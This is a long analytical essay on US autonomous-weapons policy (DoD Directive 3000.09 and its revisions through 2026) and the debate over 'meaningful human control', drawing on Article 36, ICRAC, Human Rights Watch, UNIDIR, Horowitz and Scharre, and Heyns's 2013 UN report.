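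A robot that fires at people, such as an armed border sentry, is semi-autonomous and avoids the special review if a soldier selects each person before it shoots. If the robot selects people while a soldier watches and can stop it, it needs the three approvals, because the defensive permission excludes human targets. Using rubber bullets would not exempt it, because the allowance for non-lethal weapons covers only non-kinetic force against equipment. As with the South Korean gun, a software setting could move the robot from one class to the other. The directive addresses this by forbidding commanders to modify a weapon for a use outside the permitted ones without specific approval.

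### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires all these weapons, semi-autonomous or autonomous, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, although readers often interpret it that way. Such a rule would conflict with the directive's permission for supervised weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input.

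A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force before an expected missile attack by switching a battery to automatic and limiting what it may fire at, even if nobody then decides about any particular missile. The requirement also concerns what the design allows. A crew may still never question the computer, even with every opportunity to do so, which is why other clauses require training and controls that operators can understand. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

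The Pentagon added to the confusion in June 2026, when a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An automatic Patriot launch does not fit that description unless switching the battery on counts as being in the loop. The British minister Alistair Burt had reasoned similarly about naval weapons in 2013.

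The United States gave its fullest explanation of why it preferred a flexible standard in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that the right amount of human judgement varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon, some of which a computer performs better than a person. The directive's drafters also had to write one rule for torpedoes, radar jammers and missile batteries. Requiring approval for every shot would have outlawed automatic defences that the Navy had relied on since 1980. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later oversaw the directive's revision, told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies.

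These are good reasons not to fix the same level of judgement for every weapon, but they don't explain why the directive sets no minimum level for any of them. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator supervising a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. The text doesn't settle this, and the three officials could reasonably give different answers for different weapons, or disagree with their successors.

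### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

DARPA and Lockheed Martin were developing a weapon that soon complicated the distinction between the classes. Their Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can attack ships even when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation and radio links. In tests off California in 2013, an American B-1 bomber released the missile, which flew part of the way with outside guidance and then found and hit an unmanned ship by itself. The New York Times reported the following year that in one test the missile had picked its target from three ships.

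The Pentagon treated the missile as semi-autonomous on the grounds that people choose its target. In that account, an officer selects a particular enemy ship, and the software only has to recognise it among others and steer around defences on the way. That would count as guiding a weapon to a selected target, which the directive expressly allows. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the newspaper that the missile would operate autonomously while searching for the enemy fleet. Scharre, who had by then left the Pentagon, thought it was fair to ask whether the missile crossed from semi-autonomous to autonomous. Outsiders could not settle the question because how the missile chose its target was classified.

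The long flight makes the case difficult. Suppose a missile of this kind has to fly 200 nautical miles at 500 knots, which takes 24 minutes. A ship moving at 20 knots could by then be anywhere within 8 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 200 square nautical miles. Other ships may have been in that area all along or entered it since. A pilot who fires a short-range missile at a plane in plain view can be fairly sure that nothing else is in the seeker's path, but no tactic gives a bomber crew the same assurance about a busy stretch of sea. The crew has to rely on the software to tell the ships apart, and if it makes a mistake, the missile hits a ship that nobody selected.

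That alone can't make the missile autonomous, since any homing missile may hit the wrong thing. The crew's instructions matter more. A person selects the target if the crew orders the missile to attack the destroyer that a satellite photographed half an hour ago, but the missile selects it if the order is to attack any destroyer of that class within the area. The hardware and possibly the software could be identical, so reviewers could not classify the weapon without also looking at how crews would use it.

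The missile entered service on B-1 bombers in 2018. In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full special review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, so the missile had entered service without it.

### Gubrud, Human Rights Watch and the directive's defenders

Gubrud had begun criticising the directive within a week of its release. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) called it good policy to count supervised weapons as autonomous. He summed up the rest as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." He doubted this would restrain anyone for long, because he expected the strongest pressure for an arms race to come from machines fighting machines, the use the directive makes easiest.

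He also thought the Pentagon had protected itself well against the legal argument in *Losing Humanity*. If a weapon allows appropriate judgement, the duty to obey the law of war falls on the people who use it, and critics can no longer win by showing that a computer does not understand proportionality. Meanwhile the Pentagon could answer any question about killer robots by saying that it had not approved one. Gubrud suspected that approval would not be so extraordinary, since the drafters had already written guidelines for granting it. (He counted three under secretaries among the approving officials, but there are two.)

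Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* was more favourable than one might expect from an organisation that wanted a ban. It described the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons that use lethal force, though one that officials could lift. It treated the approval by three officials as a waiver and called the clause on urgent need a "loophole within this loophole".

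The policy's wording does not support the word "moratorium", because it sets out how to get permission rather than forbidding something for a time. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In practice, Human Rights Watch was closer to the truth, because nobody used the procedure for about ten years. Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders had seen the review as a bureaucratic barrier against autonomous weapons. Scharre adds a more practical reason, which is that the 2012 text did not make clear where to send a request or whom to ask whether a weapon needed review.

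Human Rights Watch also doubted that anyone could test a weapon realistically against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. It objected that the directive did not bind the CIA, which was flying its own armed drones, and that it left open the possibility of selling autonomous weapons abroad. The directive would also expire after ten years at most, and the Pentagon might drop its restraint sooner if China or Russia fielded such weapons first.

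Defenders of the directive could fairly reply that a Pentagon order cannot bind the CIA or China. It did make senior officials responsible for a decision that a programme manager might otherwise have made alone, and CSIS described the review as "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz credited the directive with establishing a commitment to human judgement before the technology arrived. The effect of the review itself is less clear. If no weapon went through it, either the armed forces held back from building weapons that required it, or they designed and described their weapons to qualify as semi-autonomous. The public record doesn't show which, and both may have happened.

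### What changed in January 2023

The Pentagon made small changes to the directive in 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023, shortly after its ten years ran out. Horowitz called the new version "not a major policy change". The definition of an autonomous weapon stayed the same, except that "human operator" became "operator", which the glossary defines as a person. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" also stayed. Scharre, who published a commentary on the new text, thought it would have been very significant if the Pentagon had altered that phrase, because American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations. These were the main differences:

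| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation or flotilla; a general type, such as one model of tank, does not count |
| Supervised defence of manned bases and vehicles | Weapon at the base or on board | Also weapons elsewhere on the same network |
| Supervised defence of unmanned vehicles and ships | Special approval | No special approval if the targets are equipment |
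| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, plus a new special review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially |
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding); vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
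| Urgent waiver | Joint request by three officials; legal review still compulsory | Request by any one of four officials; no stated exception for the legal review |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain it |

Scharre considered the definition of a target group the most significant clarification. It answers part of the question about the anti-ship missile, since a weapon ordered to attack any ship of a certain class now clearly counts as autonomous. It would also support the view that commanders selected the targets at Sebha, where the RAF attacked one particular group of vehicles. But the definition doesn't limit how large a group may be or how long ago someone last saw it.

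Some of the changes make the rules stricter. Any autonomous weapon the Pentagon fields must have limits on where and for how long it may attack, and reviewing officials must check that its design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review unless its autonomous use is exempt. A programme office that thinks its weapon is exempt must now document why. The Pentagon also set up a working group to advise the armed forces on which weapons need review.

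Other changes loosen the rules. Under the 2012 directive, a supervised weapon could skip the review only if it defended a place or vehicle with people in it, so somebody was usually close enough to shut it down by hand. Since 2023, a supervised weapon defending an unmanned ship can skip the review too. Scharre noticed that for this use the Pentagon left out the requirement that the attack be too fast or too large for people to handle. A crewed patrol boat is equipment under the directive, so a weapon that had skipped the review could apparently fire from an unmanned ship on a patrol boat that came too close, with a supervisor watching from far away.

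The new text also omits the sentence about what a semi-autonomous weapon must do when it loses its radio link. This may matter little, because a weapon designed to start choosing targets then would have an autonomous mode and need the review. The weaker waiver clause seems more important because it no longer explicitly bans waiving the legal review, although separate Pentagon directives still require legal reviews of weapons.

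Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the extra design constraints but thought the Pentagon had missed its chance to remove the waivers and clarify the key terms. The public also learned little from the revision about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense found that the Pentagon had become more ambiguous about whether any weapon had gone through the review. By October 2023 officials were repeatedly refusing to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since asked for more information, and its defence act for 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers.

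### The directive in 2026

The 2023 version is probably still in force, but it is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets out a policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

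Trump's order did not specify what should change in the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He warned that an enemy might even provoke such accidents by fooling a hastily fielded weapon, so that the country hosting American forces would expel them. Horowitz was less worried. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive required, but he thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

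The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed this in its draft of the annual defence bill, which *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes in detail. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the special review legal requirements. It would also make the standard more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. A new database would collect failures and near misses. These provisions would address some of the complaints about vagueness, and the records would help an investigator find out why a learned system had chosen the wrong target. But a person would still not have to approve each attack. The draft also gives the Pentagon's testing office more work in the same year that the Pentagon has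 asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, instructing it to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill on 8 December. Provisions will become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill. Until then, the judgement standard is a Pentagon policy that a defence secretary can rewrite.

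Two analyses from that summer propose changes to the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it only commands the drones that carry out the attack. The existing definition may already cover such software, since it refers to a weapon system rather than a single missile or drone, but CSIS thinks the Pentagon still looks mainly at the object that explodes.

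The proposal would bring a program that ran a whole fleet of drones under the special review. Its effect on software that recommends targets for a person to approve is less clear. Such software is not autonomous under CSIS's proposed definition, but CSIS also wants the directive to cover any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include it. Which of these applies matters a great deal for a system like Maven, whose users approve targets that software has proposed. The 2023 directive does not require the special review as long as a person selects the targets, however many the software proposes in a day.

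## Article 36 and the phrase "meaningful human control"

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum. In April 2013, five months after the directive came out, the British campaign group Article 36 proposed one. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed what people would have to know and do for their control to be meaningful. The group was responding to the Ministry of Defence's doctrine note on unmanned aircraft and to Lord Astor's promise that weapons would always be under human control.

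### Where the words came from

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". But Mark Gubrud, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), had already used it in passing. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by ICRAC and dated 19 November 2012, he noted that ships' guns such as the Phalanx have to fire too quickly for "meaningful human control or even supervision". He proposed a stricter principle, that all violent force against people should be "fully under human control", with an exception for defences against incoming weapons.

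Earlier wordings mostly described what machines must not do. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed discussing a ban on machines that decide to kill. In October 2010 a majority at an expert workshop in Berlin declared it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force. They added that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision, which is close to one of Article 36's later requirements. But they did not say what that person had to know, and neither did Astor in March 2013. Article 36 added the idea that a person can have some control over a weapon but not enough.

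### From a forbidden machine to a required person

Article 36 had first focused on the weapons themselves. In March 2012 Bolton, Nash and Moyes, in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, called for a "red line at fully autonomous targeting" that would cover weapons from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex robots. They argued that mines and robots have the same basic fault because both respond with force to a signal, whether the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. They conceded that missile defence might need separate consideration.

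A ban of that kind depends on agreement about which machines are fully autonomous, and no such agreement existed. After Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* warned that it might be unwise to tie the case against these weapons too closely to what robots could or could not do.

Starting with the human role avoids both difficulties. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks, Article 36 explained that autonomy causes worry because of the human role it removes. Governments should therefore describe that role first and then ask whether a given weapon removes it, which they can do even for weapons nobody has built. *Filling the Empty Box*, an article from the European Society of International Law, later credited this approach with avoiding the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

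The approach also suited British politics. Ministers had already promised human control, so Article 36 only had to ask them what they meant by it. "It doesn't seem a lot to ask," said Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, in Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. The group still wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but would now justify the ban on the grounds that nobody could properly control the weapons' attacks.

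The new standard also covers weapons that a ban on autonomy would not. In November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* gave diplomats the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, since nothing fires without them, but they only relay a signal and have no basis for judging whether to fire.

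### The three requirements

The first requirement, information, is that the operator and the others who plan the attack must know enough about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The second, action, is that a person must do something to start the attack, so a chance to veto it is not enough. The third, accountability, is that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

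Article 36 did not claim that the list was complete. But it rejected the argument that setting a weapon's parameters is sufficient, because nobody imagined a fully autonomous weapon operating without them. Two months later, the minister Alistair Burt used almost exactly the rejected argument when discussing naval guns.

The requirements apply to each attack because the legal duties in Additional Protocol I do, including the duties to check a target, choose the means of attack and call it off if necessary. The people who plan an attack must also judge the military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. It rejected the common question of whether robots could "follow the law". In its view, a weapon programmed to fire at the heat of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying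 a legal rule, and a commander has to foresee that process when deciding whether the attack is lawful.

An attack can still include many explosions and targets, but Article 36 insisted that it have some limit in space, time or concept. Otherwise a general could describe a month's fighting across a province as one attack, approve it based on its expected overall results, and never consider the villages where the harm would be excessive. The group feared that autonomous weapons would gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way. National reviews of new weapons might not prevent this, since the reviewers would be using the broader meaning too. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), likewise calls for control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations".

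### Area and time as a form of control

Some weapons already in service choose their own targets within an area that a person has set. Article 36 discussed artillery shells of this kind, such as the German SMArt 155, in its 2013 memo. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then look for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell hits the first match. The commander cannot influence which vehicle it hits.

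Article 36 accepted that this can still count as control. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else in the area the weapon might hit. The commander must know which objects will trigger the sensor, since a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a hot engine, and whether any of them are there.

The second kind of knowledge can go out of date quickly, as an invented example shows. A commander sees that a square of desert, 2 kilometres on each side, is empty and sends a weapon to search it. Cars in the district travel at 60 kilometres an hour. If the search ends one minute after the commander's last look, only a car that was within 1 kilometre of the square could have driven in, so the commander needs knowledge of roughly 15 square kilometres. If it ends an hour after the last look, a car could have come from 60 kilometres away, and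 the area grows to almost 12,000 square kilometres. The time is counted from the last look rather than from the weapon's launch. The type of surroundings also matters, and Article 36 thought a large area of sea might be easier to understand than a much smaller area of land.

Gubrud rejected this form of control before Article 36 proposed it. He argued in the ICRAC essay that a commander cannot take responsibility in advance for violent acts in circumstances nobody can fully foresee, even within limits of space and time. Doing so would be "a mere pretense of responsibility". His argument seems too strong for a search that lasts a minute, because artillery crews have always accepted that someone may walk into the target area while a shell is in the air. The argument is much more convincing for a machine that patrols for a week.

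iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, made the narrower criticism to diplomats that limits on space and time may help a commander reduce the harm a system does, but do not make the system more predictable. This matters most for a learned classifier, whose mistakes are hard to foresee. A smaller search area reduces the number of things the weapon can wrongly hit, but the commander still does not know which of them it will hit.

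UNIDIR asked how such limits would work in practice. Someone might reactivate a weapon each time its permitted period ran out, and nobody could easily verify that a machine beyond radio range had stopped searching. There are precedents, though, such as a 1907 treaty that limited how long unanchored sea mines could stay active.

### Testing the standard at Sebha

The RAF's Brimstone salvo near Sebha in 2011 is a useful test of the phrase "meaningful human control" because people decided almost everything about the attack except the individual vehicles to hit, which the missiles selected.

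If each of the 24 missiles was a separate attack, the salvo failed the standard, because nobody made a separate judgement about each vehicle. But Article 36 accepted that an attack could have several targets, and in a 2016 paper it discussed a very similar case. It thought a weapon that struck the individual vehicles of a fighting group might be reasonable if the group was in a bounded area that the commander knew about. On that reading, the Sebha salvo was a single attack on a group of vehicles.

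It may have been three, because Lake says the two aircraft fired in three bursts. The crew could in principle have looked at the burning vehicles before the last burst and decided whether the rest were still worth attacking. None of the published accounts gives the interval, and if it was a few seconds, the distinction matters little. The law would also have required more than one judgement if the vehicles had stood in separate groups around the town, because Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a populated area as if they were one.

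The information requirement is the hardest to assess. NATO had located the vehicles, and commanders had approved the site. The Ministry of Defence called the flight "armed reconnaissance", which suggests that the crews were also observing the area themselves, but the ministry did not report what they saw. The crews knew the purpose of the mission and what a Brimstone's small warhead does.

The Tornado crews could not know why the missile would select any particular vehicle. Article 36 seems to have written that part of the requirement for a computer that suggests a target and waits for an answer, but a crew has nothing to examine when a missile selects its target in flight. The 2016 paper has a more suitable version, which requires users to know what types of object the weapon will accept as targets, including types they do not intend to hit. The Tornado crews presumably knew that the missile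 looked for tanks, but it is less clear whether they knew how often it mistook something else for one.

The crews met the requirement for action each time they released missiles. If a missile had hit a bus, the commanders who approved the site and the crews who fired could all have been questioned. Responsibility for an error in the seeker's software would have been harder to assign, because the 2013 accountability requirement covers the people who assess the information and carry out the attack, but not the engineers. Article 36 extended that requirement in 2016 to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology.

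So the salvo probably met the 2013 standard, if it counts as one attack or three and the surveillance was recent. Article 36 later added that people might need to be able to intervene when weapons operate over a longer period. The salvo did less well on this requirement because the crews probably could not recall a Brimstone, although the search lasted only about a minute.

If the same vehicles had been scattered across 20 kilometres of farmland, crews firing the same missiles with the same switches could have failed the standard, because nobody would have known enough about what else was in the area. Article 36 gave no figure for the point at which an attack would stop meeting the standard. It said that there was none in law either, and that governments would have to work it out.

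### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, set a much higher standard. Noel Sharkey chaired ICRAC, and Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36. They divided human control of weapons into five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
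4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

They accepted even the first level only under strict conditions. The person must be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, have enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to stop the attack quickly. The second level might meet these conditions. They rejected the third because experiments had shown that it produces automation bias. At the fourth level, the attack goes ahead if the person is unsure, whereas the law presumes that a doubtful target is civilian.

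The difference between the second and third levels may be smaller than it looks. An operator who always picks the first name on a list of four is no more in control than one who approves a single name. In March 2014 Sharkey softened his position by accepting that the third level could be adequate if the operator had enough time to deliberate. ICRAC nevertheless presented the strict conditions to the UN talks that May as the minimum for meaningful human control.

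### UNIDIR's question and the American version

UNIDIR proposed no standard of its own, but it pointed out that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from Article 36's phrase, and asked what humans were supposed to control. Whether the salvo at Sebha was under human control depends on the answer. If people must control the weapon system, a reliable design and proper testing may be enough. If they must control individual attacks, as Article 36 wanted, the salvo probably meets the standard. If they must control the "critical functions", which the ICRC listed as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, the salvo fails, because the missile did most of that itself.

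UNIDIR also listed eight matters that affect control. Several were familiar, such as the weapon's function and its limits in space and time, but others were missing from Article 36's requirements. UNIDIR asked whether weapons that attack equipment could have more autonomy than weapons that attack people, and whether fixed weapons could have more autonomy than mobile ones that search for targets. It was sceptical of its own suggestions, because armies have often used weapons for purposes their designers never planned.

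The American version came from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who both worked on the Pentagon's directive at different times. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), began with how soldiers already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, for example, has only information from sensors and computers and perhaps a few seconds to decide. They thought this pilot was clearly in control because, unlike the person who presses a button when a light comes on, the pilot uses that information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

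They found three components in these cases. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Operators also have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Finally, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. One person doesn't need to know everything, since a pilot can rely on lawyers and planners to have checked the target.

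The versions give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Article 36's 2013 requirements | The five levels of early 2014 | The three components of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salvo like the one at Sebha, with no way to recall the missiles | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A program selects one target and a well-informed soldier approves it | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An automatic missile defence that a crew can only halt | Depends on what counts as one attack | Forbidden | Allowed |
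| A weapon attacks several convoys in a week after one informed decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Possibly allowed |
| A well-informed crew fires a weapon it has never trained with | Not ruled out | Not addressed | Forbidden |

The fourth case shows the most important disagreement between Article 36 and the Americans Horowitz and Scharre, who required an informed decision about the use of the weapon, not about each attack. If a commander could be confident on Monday that everything a machine would do by Sunday was lawful, their components would not clearly rule out its use. Their version is stricter in the last case, which matches the history of Patriot, whose crews lacked the training to question what they saw. Article 36 added predictable, reliable and understandable technology to its own list in 2016.

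### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase risked becoming "an empty platitude". Worse, governments might think they had solved the problem by agreeing to it, even though each meant something different by it.

Article 36 replied to such critics that it had always offered the phrase as a way to organise a debate, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody defined the control required. UNIDIR also noted that treaties already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". However, states have argued over that term for more than a century.

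The choice of adjective probably matters less than either side suggested. Human Rights Watch said the United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgement", and complained that this wording could let states exercise judgement when designing a weapon but not when operating it (Meyer, 2016). But UNIDIR had noticed that some people would interpret "human control" in the same way. The words "over individual attacks" prevent this reading, but other users of the phrase often left them out.

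### Would accepted weapons fail?

Horowitz and Scharre objected most sharply to ICRAC's conditions. They pointed out that soldiers have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. A standard that hardly any weapon has ever met does not help to identify what is new about autonomy. This is a good argument against ICRAC, but it does not apply to Article 36, which asked for "adequate" information, the word Horowitz and Scharre said they preferred.

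They went further and argued that no definition is practical if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. Their examples included the automatic defences that at least 30 countries had against missiles, rockets and aircraft. But in the same paper they cited the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real case of the accountability gap that meaningful human control is meant to close. If so, at least one of these defences was not under proper control, and a definition that approves all of them in advance would not have excluded it.

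Article 36 preferred to make governments explain themselves. In its 2013 memo, it asked them to show in detail how people controlled the weapons they already had and, if they could not, to say on what basis they could make promises about future ones. Some existing weapons might have failed this test, but the group would have accepted that, since it had wanted from the beginning for its red line to rule out anti-vehicle mines.

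### Does the law already require it?

Horowitz and Scharre described two schools of thought. One saw meaningful human control as only a way of designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law. The other saw it as a separate rule, under which a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would remain if a weapon met all the existing rules, but did not choose between the two views.

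Article 36 took a middle position in 2013, conceding that no existing rule explicitly required such control but arguing that the structure of the law assumes it. Asaro had made a similar argument in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*. Both arguments are open to the reply that a commander who sets a machine's limits in advance has also made a judgement. Gubrud was more candid. He thought the principle had to be declared as a new one, because earlier lawmakers had never faced the threat and nobody could derive it from existing law.

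The objection does less to weaken the case for a treaty than it might seem to, since treaties exist to create duties that the law does not yet contain. Human Rights Watch and IHRC noted that disarmament treaties already prohibit several weapons that lack human control. They also saw a practical advantage in a new duty, which would allow a commander to be prosecuted for using a weapon without meaningful control whether or not it killed anyone unlawfully. A court would then not have to decide whether the commander could have foreseen a particular death.

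### Control as an end in itself

A harder objection, which also applied to Asaro's case for human decisions, is that control is valuable only if it leads to better attacks. UNIDIR considered an alternative standard that would judge a weapon only by how predictably it complied with the law. Testers could measure this before deployment and compare the weapon with soldiers. But battlefields differ from test ranges, and the software would have to use data in place of human judgement. UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classified all males between 15 and 45 as combatants, a category similar to the one used by the human drone crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan.

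In one reply, Article 36 accepts the terms of the objection and argues that a person who judges a specific attack in a small area over a short time can estimate the danger to civilians more accurately than one who approves a large operation. This is probably true, but it is a claim about results, and better software could overturn it.

Article 36 also replied in 2013 that the law of war has force because people repeatedly choose to obey it when they could do otherwise, and that they develop it by arguing over hard cases. Nobody would want to field a machine that was free to break the law, and a machine without that freedom cannot choose to comply. Handing the decisions to machines would therefore change the law itself, even if every attack turned out well. Article 36 did not try to weigh this gradual loss against the civilians that machines might save in the near term, which would be a difficult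 comparison to make.

### Tracking, tracing and tests

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of what such control consists of, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted it from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. Its "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its "tracing" condition requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

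A Brimstone over empty desert tracks its commander's reason to hit tanks and not cars, but not the reason to spare a crew that is trying to surrender. A person with a finger on the trigger might satisfy neither condition, while an engineer far from the battlefield could help to satisfy both. The theory therefore explains what is wrong with the light and the button better than a rule about positive action does. But if software tracked a commander's reasons well enough, the theory might also allow a weapon to move from one attack to the next and still count as under control, which Article 36 would forbid.

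Neither condition comes with a way to measure it. In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggested a more practical approach, replacing the single standard with a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon works. The "then" part would state which of five types of control, adapted from Sharkey's levels, the law required. An inspector could check compliance with such a rule much more easily than decide whether control was "meaningful", although governments would have to agree on a long list of rules.

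Of Article 36's requirements, action is the easiest to test, because a log can record who pressed what and when. Accountability depends on the courts and the military hierarchy. To test the information requirement, an army could run exercises in which the computer sometimes recommends the wrong target, and count how often operators refuse. If they approve nearly all the wrong targets, they are just pressing a button when prompted. A good result would be harder to interpret. An operator who correctly refused 20 wrong recommendations out of 20 might still, by the usual statistical standard, accept as many as one in seven over the long run. Operators in an exercise also expect to be tested, so they may be more alert than a Patriot crew near the end of a quiet night.

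## The first United Nations debates and what followed

Hardly any government had taken a public position on autonomous weapons when Article 36 published its three requirements in April 2013, but 44 had done so by the end of that year. The discussion between governments began on 30 May 2013, when the South African lawyer Christof Heyns presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings.

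### What Heyns asked states to suspend

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, defined "lethal autonomous robotics" in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's directive. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on "at least" the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year, and states to be more open about how they review new weapons.

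His list leaves out research and development, although his press statement of 30 May, which Lawfare reprinted, called for a pause in "development and deployment". He may have left them out on purpose, since he thought that research was hard to regulate without infringing scientific freedom, and that the same robot could defuse bombs or carry a gun. A state that followed the list literally could still have designed an autonomous weapon, as long as it did not test it.

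Heyns wanted states to act early because, as with other new technologies, people who have invested in a weapon resist control once it exists. Before then, however, nobody knows enough about its risks to write good rules. He recalled that states had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance.

Heyns was less absolute than Human Rights Watch about whether such weapons could comply with the law. He thought a machine might comply in some settings, for example if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, and he considered that armies might be obliged to use robots that spared more civilians. But he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use them. He also doubted that fewer deaths in each war would mean fewer deaths overall, because governments that risked none of their own soldiers might fight more often. He would treat a robot with a person on the loop as having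 no human in the loop at all if it decided in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor could not practically get at.

### Machines deciding on life and death

Heyns then asked whether it might be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law and would save lives on average. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if the answer was yes, no technical improvement could make the weapons acceptable. The objection also applies to attacks on enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill.

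He starts from the observation that law and morality generally expect people to make the gravest decisions. The Hague Convention requires combatants to have a person in command, for example, and courts avoid trying people in their absence. Someone who decides to kill has to live with having done it, and deliberating gives them a chance to hold back. A machine has neither morality nor a life to lose, so it cannot bear that burden.

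Heyns added that it is dangerous to judge robots by the minimum the law demands of soldiers. Some soldiers fall below that minimum, but others spare an enemy they were entitled to shoot, and a robot calibrated to the minimum would do neither. This goes further than the usual worry about robots committing war crimes, because something would be lost even if the robots never broke a rule. Engineers could program a machine to be more restrained than the law requires, but that restraint would be a policy chosen in advance rather than mercy towards a particular person.

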